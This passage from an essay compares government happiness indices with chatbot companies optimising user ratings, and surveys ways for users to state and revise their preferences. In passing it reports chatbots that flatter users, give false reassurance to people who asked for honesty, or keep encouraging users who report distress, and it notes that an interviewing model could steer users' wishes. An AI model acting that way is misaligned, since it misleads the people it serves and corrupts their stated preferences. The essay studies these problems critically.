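But a company also has a reason to keep its figures accurate. A government publishes a happiness index partly to impress voters, while a company uses ratings mostly to decide what to build. If it distorts them, it may release a product that people abandon. The temptation to distort scores is therefore strongest when the company publishes them or when they determine an employee's bonus. A company may also care little about accuracy if its profits depend on how much people use the chatbot rather than on whether it helps them.

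The Lucas critique is less of a problem for a company than for a government. A government often has to predict the effects of a new policy from data collected under the old one. A company can run an A/B test on every new version, although a short test may miss slow changes. These tests offer less protection against Goodhart's law if the company judges the results by the same ratings it used in training.

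Users can also leave a chatbot much more easily than citizens can leave a country. A chatbot that annoys people will lose them to a competitor, whatever its published score. Being able to leave protects people less against a chatbot that they like but that harms them, such as the sycophantic model in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. Leaving can also be hard for someone who has built their work around a chatbot or become attached to it, as the protests over GPT-4o showed.

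Users don't vote for a company's managers. This weakens the objection that maximising a score bypasses democracy, because a company never had a duty to govern by its customers' consent, and a user can ignore a chatbot's advice but not a tax. However, it also removes the remedy that Frey and Stutzer rely on, since they expect constitutional rules and competition between parties to make politicians serve the public. A company answers to its owners, regulators, courts and customers, none of whom has to ask users what the chatbot should aim for.

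The analogy is weakest when it comes to people answering strategically. A left-wing citizen knows that a low happiness score would embarrass a right-wing government, but most chatbot users probably can't plan their answers this way, because they have little idea whether a thumbs-down trains the next model, goes into a report or does nothing. People who wanted GPT-4o back may be an exception, since they had a reason to give its successor poor ratings however good its answers were. In general, a company should worry less about users lying than about its own choices of what to ask, whom to ask and what to reward.

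The same lack of knowledge strengthens the complaint about metric stations. Someone who answers a government survey at least knows she is answering one. A chatbot user may return the next day because she has a deadline, and the company may count her visit as evidence that she likes the chatbot's new personality. She would then have helped decide how the chatbot treats other people without knowing it.

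## Improving how users state and revise their preferences

The second remedy is to help users say what they want, check what the system has understood and change their minds, instead of looking for a better score to maximise. For example, a company that wants to know whether a returning user likes its chatbot's new personality could ask her, and let her change it if she doesn't.

### Using happiness research to inform people

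Frey and Stutzer want happiness research to help people pursue their own idea of a good life. Stutzer thinks the findings are mainly useful for showing people where their own choices tend to disappoint them and for helping them compare institutions, the rules and arrangements under which everyone chooses.

Smoking is one of Stutzer's examples. In European data, he and Reto Odermatt found that smokers who wanted to quit were more satisfied with their lives under a comprehensive smoking ban. This fits the theory that seeing others smoke triggers cravings that defeat the plan to quit. Higher cigarette taxes were associated with lower life satisfaction in Europe, although an earlier American study had found that they made likely smokers happier. Stutzer would bring all these findings into public debate, where smokers who don't want to quit can argue back.

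Frey and Stutzer also favour publishing separate happiness figures for regions and towns, so that voters can compare their politicians with those in neighbouring areas. They think researchers should study institutions such as self-binding mechanisms, by which people limit their own later choices.

A chatbot company could use its research in the same way. If it found, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, that a sycophantic chatbot slightly lowers people's satisfaction with their social lives, it could retrain the chatbot for everyone, or tell users this and let them decide how much agreement they want.

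### Procedural utility

Stutzer's argument depends partly on procedural utility, the value people place on how a decision is made, regardless of its result. Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Beyond Outcomes*, trace it to institutions, activities and the way people treat each other. Someone may value a vote because it treats citizens as equals, enjoy gambling even when she loses, or care whether a police officer speaks to her with respect. She may also prefer to make her own decision even when she expects someone else would make a slightly better one.

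To measure procedural utility, Frey and Stutzer used interviews with more than 6,000 residents of Switzerland from 1992 to 1994. Average life satisfaction was 8.2 out of 10. The 26 cantons, Switzerland's states, differ in how easily citizens can force a vote on a law or on public spending, for example in how many signatures they must collect and how quickly. Frey and Stutzer scored each canton's rights from 1 to 6. People in cantons with strong rights might be happier because those cantons have better policies, so they compared citizens with foreign residents, who live with the results of votes but can't take part in them.

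Citizens were more satisfied than foreigners in both kinds of canton, and the gap was wider where rights were stronger:

0.80 points (strong rights) − 0.55 points (weak rights) = 0.25 points

Frey and Stutzer attribute the extra 0.25 points to procedural utility. After they allowed for income, health, language and other differences, each extra point on the rights scale went with a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the share of citizens who were completely satisfied with their lives, and the rise was 2.3 points smaller for foreigners. So about two-thirds of the benefit seemed to come from the right to take part, and the rest from better policies. The procedural part came to about 9.1 percentage points between Geneva, which had the weakest rights, and Basel-Landschaft, which had the strongest. The difference between the highest and lowest income groups was smaller, at 6.5 points. Having the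 rights mattered, but the researchers found no clear benefit from actual voting.

These are correlations across 26 cantons, and interpreting them this way requires assuming that foreigners gain as much from good policies as citizens do. If cantons with strong rights also treated foreigners worse, that would widen the gap too. Culture is another possible cause, because direct democracy is strongest in German-speaking cantons. Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, used newer survey data and found no robust link with life satisfaction once they controlled for language. Frey and Stutzer had controlled for language too, so the disagreement may come from the data or the method.

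Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, found no substantial effect on happiness either. They found some evidence that direct democracy makes people more satisfied with how democracy works, but the benefit came from using the rights rather than merely having them. Frey and Stutzer reported nearly the reverse.

The Indonesian village experiment gives firmer evidence because Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, randomly assigned the method of choosing projects. According to MIT News, about 80% of villagers voted where projects were chosen by direct ballot, some 20 times as many as took part in the usual meetings. Voters were more likely, by a margin of 18%, to say that the project would benefit them. The experiment measured satisfaction with a decision rather than with life as a whole. People seem to value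 a say in decisions that affect them, but it is doubtful that this makes their lives noticeably happier.

Changing a chatbot's settings is very different from voting in a referendum, so the comparison supports only a modest conclusion, that users may value being able to tell a chatbot how to treat them even if they seldom do so. Frey and Stutzer also point out that procedures can lower welfare by tiring people or forcing them into a decision, and a chatbot that asked five questions before giving a recipe would do both.

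### Asking before answering

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, give the example of a user who says she enjoys reading about tennis. She might follow the professional tour or want to improve her own serve, and she may not think to say which. Their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), has a language model interview her:

1. The model receives a short description of the task, such as recommending articles.
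2. It asks an open-ended question or a yes-or-no question, or invents an example for her to accept or reject.
3. She replies in her own words, and the model takes her answers into account when it writes the next question.
4. After five minutes, the model uses the transcript to predict how she would judge cases they haven't discussed.

The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

α × the user's effort + β × the disagreement between the model's predictions and her own judgments

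The weights α and β express how much each matters. A long interview might predict a user's judgments very well and still not be worth her time.

Li and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 and 388 participants. The tasks were recommending articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. They compared the interviews with asking participants to write a paragraph about what they wanted. The interviews led to better predictions in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the written paragraph in all three tasks, though the moral task had too few participants to rule out chance. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less demanding.

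One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". He presumably wanted the same thing throughout but hadn't thought of universities until he saw an example. This is a good reason to let users correct their instructions after seeing their effects.

A chatbot has more reason to ask a question when it is less sure what the user wants. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the woman wants her letter to her brother polished and a 40% chance that she wants an opinion on sending it. If the right kind of help is worth 1 and the wrong kind 0, acting on the likelier guess is worth 0.6 on average. Asking is worth 1 minus the nuisance of the question, so the chatbot should ask if the nuisance is below 0.4. If it were 95% sure, it should ask only if the nuisance were below 0.05.

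GATE shows that a short interview can help a model predict what someone will say they want. The experiment had only 20 to 30 people for each combination of task and method, and it didn't measure whether getting what they said they wanted made anyone better off.

### Instructions that users can see and correct

Some preferences apply to more than one request, so the system needs a record of them. Akbulut and colleagues point to ChatGPT's "custom instructions" and Gemini's "personal context", where users can write down how they want to be treated or what the model should know. Chatbots can also store memories from earlier conversations, but users may not know what those memories contain.

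Even a faithful record involves some interpretation. In one arm of Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, a language model turned each participant's survey answers into a short description, so a score of four out of five could become "often stays on task". Memories inferred from behaviour leave more room for error. If someone came for comfort three times in a bad week, the chatbot might record that she prefers reassurance and go on comforting her long after the week was over. Calacci found that stored summaries made models agree with users more often, which makes this a practical worry.

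*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes letting users adjust their social media feeds with instructions in ordinary language, an approach that would also suit chatbots. A user might ask for more posts about a health programme, and the system would add that instruction to a log in her settings. She could strengthen or weaken the instruction if the feed changed too little or too much, and rewrite it whenever she changed her mind. The proposal is partly for people who habitually click on posts they wish they didn't see, since the usual algorithm shows them more of the same after each click.

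*PILOT* (2025) describes a working system of this general kind on the social network Bluesky, along with two studies of people using it. Quick reactions helped participants steer the feed while they browsed, and written rules suited deliberate decisions about what they wanted. Tools for inspecting the system's record helped them find and repair preferences that had built up over time. Participants kept switching between these controls. More powerful controls weren't always more work, because the effort depended on whether people could understand what the system had recorded and see what it did.

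For a chatbot, this suggests that each memory entry should give its date, its subject and whether the user wrote it or the model inferred it. A user can reconsider an entry such as "Challenge me about money, March" much more easily than a hidden guess about their personality.

### Choosing the chatbot's role

Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose from a menu of three roles. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her when it matters. The menu would explain in plain language when each role will disagree and how it handles uncertainty and risky requests. The user could switch roles at any time.

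The role a user chooses for a chatbot can become unsuitable partway through a conversation. Anderson and colleagues cite reported cases in which users mentioned mounting distress or lost sleep and the chatbot carried on as an enthusiastic collaborator. They want the system to watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance or growing certainty based on weak evidence. It could then slow down, say what it has noticed and ask whether the user wants a different role. If that didn't help, it could challenge the user more firmly or suggest outside support.

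A coach would tie its reasons for disagreeing to the user's own goals. In an experiment by Landes and others, which Akbulut and colleagues summarise, people were much less inclined to adopt an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. This gives some support for requiring reasons, and suggests that good ones may help users tell useful criticism from contrariness.

Nobody has tested these three roles as Anderson and colleagues describe them, and naming a role in a menu does little to guarantee that the model will behave that way. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training on validation-seeking users made a model more likely to give false reassurance even to people who had asked for honesty. A company that offers a coach should test whether it disagrees with users when they are wrong but not when they are right.

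### Ranking a feed by what people say they want

Users can also look back at what a system has shown them and say whether they want more of it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see more like it.

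Overall, users liked the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than those in the recent-tweets feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets as a whole were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side. Earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so engagement and stated preference diverged on politics.

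Milli and colleagues then worked out what a feed ranked by stated preference would contain. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each user's ten highest-scoring tweets. Compared with Twitter's own selection, this feed was less partisan and less hostile, with less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness.

These gains had a drawback, because nearly all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. People's stated preferences appear to partly reflect a wish to avoid political opponents, and people don't seem to mind much when those opponents are insulted. Milli and colleagues contrast this with research on Facebook by Agan and others, in which ranking by stated preference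 reduced people's exposure to their own group. That research defined groups by race or religion, and people may be more deliberate about favouring their political side.

A small change to the ranking rule avoided much of the drawback. When two tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues ranked the less hostile one higher instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. However, the change adds a value that users hadn't stated, and someone has to decide that it should count.

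The feed was a simulation based on about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement. A platform could choose from a far larger pool, which might include civil posts from the other side. The researchers also surveyed people only once, so they couldn't tell whether people would have kept liking the new feed or been happier with it.

Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examines this gap among young adults who get news from social media. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the values expressed in 715 Americans' feeds with the values those people said they held. Epstein and colleagues trace the mismatch to tensions in what people engage with. If they are right, an algorithm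 that faithfully follows clicks will reproduce a conflict the user already has.

### Values behind a request, and decisions for a group

A stated preference may express only part of what someone cares about. The woman might tell a chatbot that she wants her letter to be honest. If it asks what she looks for in an honest letter, she may say she wants her brother to learn what hurt her without having to defend himself. The chatbot can then judge the draft by that standard, which the three paragraphs of accusations don't meet.

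Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman turned this kind of questioning into a procedure in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A language model interviews people about how a chatbot should answer a difficult question and what they pay attention to when they choose well in such a situation. It then writes a short "values card" for them to correct. Other participants read about someone who moved from one value to another and vote on whether that person became wiser. Their votes form a "moral graph", whose arrows point towards the values that people consider wiser in that situation.

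In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, including one about abortion, about 89% of participants felt well represented by the process. A similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value didn't rank first. These results are better evidence that people valued the process than that the chatbot gave good advice, since the trial didn't follow anyone who acted on its answers. The model that conducts the interview also writes the card, so a persuasive summary could lead someone to endorse a value they hadn't expressed.

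Some choices need input from a group, because a company has to set defaults for users who never choose. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system that mediates between people who disagree on political questions. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. The system drafts several joint statements, predicts how each member would rank them and uses a voting rule to pick one. The members criticise it, and the system revises it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided.

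A company could ask such groups how often a chatbot should challenge people by default. That would give users some say over the rule, which average ratings don't. The groups' answer could still be wrong, and a compromise that suits most members could be bad for a few vulnerable users.

### Objections to relying on stated preferences

All these methods depend on users taking part, and most people leave settings alone. If 5% of users choose a role, the default still determines how the chatbot treats the other 95%. The company therefore still has to choose a target for the default. It can reduce this problem by asking users to choose at a useful moment, such as the first time they seek advice on a large purchase, instead of hiding the choice in a menu.

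Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, ran a trial of prompts that encouraged people to review their content settings. It measured whether people clicked through and whether the settings they chose matched the preferences they reported having outside the experiment. The second measure matters at least as much as the first, because a prompt doesn't help people who open the menu and choose settings they don't want.

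Users may also ignore controls that don't last. According to *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, a Dutch court told Meta to let users easily choose a feed that doesn't rely on profiling and to keep that choice in place. Meta had been switching users back to profiled feeds, which the court called a "dark pattern", meaning a design that steers people against their own wishes. There is demand for controls that work. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of custom feeds are publicly available and that some have tens of thousands of users, although most tools only help people remove harmful content.

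Questions can also steer the answers. "Would you like honest feedback?" will probably get more agreement than "Would you like me to criticise your work?", though agreeing to either might turn on the same coach. Li and colleagues tested for such an effect by comparing the later judgments of people the model had interviewed with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no shift. But five minutes of questions about articles or email addresses is weak evidence about conversations on a marriage. In Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment, specialists usually followed an agent's arbitrary choices, mostly without noticing its influence. A company can at least vary the wording of its questions at random, as Gallup did with question order, and distrust any preference that changes with the wording.

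A deeper objection is that what people say they want may be no wiser than what they choose. A man who asks for more foreign news and then reads about football may have weak self-control, or he may have asked for foreign news because it sounds more respectable. Milli and colleagues' participants considered their answers and still kept the insults aimed at their opponents. The participant who accepted an ".edu" address showed better judgement about that particular case than about the general rule.

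Defenders of the remedy can treat a stated preference as something to try out, without claiming that reflection is always right. The man could have two weeks of foreign news, look back at what he read and choose again. He would know more than he did when he made either the request or the clicks. This works well for feeds and tone of voice, but not for decisions that people can make only once.

Finally, a system that helps people reflect can shape what they conclude. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. If X had then asked those users what they wanted to see, their answers would partly have reflected the feed. Carroll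 and colleagues' question of which self should judge therefore applies to both the chatbot's interviews and its advice.

Any system that asks questions will influence the answers, but some kinds of influence are easier to guard against than others. The company shouldn't reward the interviewing model for how pleased people are with the interview, or the model will learn to suggest wishes that are easy to satisfy. The company can keep users' original words beside the model's summary. It can also have a second model, with different instructions, interview a sample of the same people to see whether they reach the same conclusions. Disagreement would show that the interviewer affects the answers, but agreement wouldn't rule out bias, since two models trained in similar ways might share one.

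### Encouragement today, a challenge last month

Suppose Daniel once bought a van on impulse and regretted it. Last month, he told his chatbot to challenge him before he spent a lot of money. Tonight he writes that he is exhausted, will sign a five-year lease for a café on Friday, and just wants to hear that he can do it. A chatbot trained to maximise thumbs-up ratings would encourage him.

The results of the two remedies depend on what people like Daniel have already done. Suppose 100 of them give the chatbot the same instruction and request. Sixty have checked the lease and the costs, and six of those will regret signing whatever the chatbot says. Of the 40 who haven't checked, 20 will regret signing if the chatbot only encourages them, and ten will if it challenges them first.

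| What the chatbot does | Regrets | People challenged against tonight's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 26 | 0 |
| Challenges everyone | 16 | 100 |
| Reminds them of the instruction and asks; the 40 choose a challenge | 16 | 0 |
| Reminds them and asks; everyone still chooses encouragement | 26 | 0 |

A chatbot trained only to reduce regret, and unable to tell who had checked, would learn either to challenge everyone or to ask in order to get the third result. If people mostly dismissed the reminder, it would learn to stop asking and challenge everyone. It would use Daniel's instruction and his request only to predict how he will feel later. This would protect people who are too tired to protect themselves, but 60 people who had checked would face questions they had already answered, on a night when they wanted support.

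Under the second remedy, the chatbot would point out that Daniel asked it to challenge him about money, and that a lease seems to count. It would ask whether he wants that now, or encouragement tonight and the hard questions before Friday. Neither message automatically overrides the other. Daniel was calmer when he wrote last month's, but tonight's may reflect things he has learned since. The earlier instruction also covers only money, so it wouldn't have applied if he had asked for encouragement the night before a driving test.

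If he chooses encouragement, the chatbot can honestly say that he has worked towards this for months and that nerves are normal before a big commitment. It shouldn't tell him that the café will succeed.

Daniel might have foreseen tonight's request and included "even if I ask you not to" in the instruction he wrote last month, which would make it self-binding. The chatbot could then raise the most serious open question, perhaps whether he can leave the lease early, before encouraging him. He should still be able to cancel the instruction, but he might have chosen a one-day delay before the cancellation takes effect. A limit he set on his own choices is much easier to defend than one the company set for him.

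If everyone picks encouragement, the second remedy does no better than cheering. Only evidence about what happens afterwards can show how often they do. The company could ask a random sample of users some months later whether they regret signing, and compare those who took the challenge with those who declined it. The two groups would differ in other ways, so the company should also randomly vary the wording of the chatbot's reminder. If the fourth row of the table turned out to be true, the company could offer the self-binding version more prominently and publish the result, which Daniel could read while calm, before writing his next instruction.
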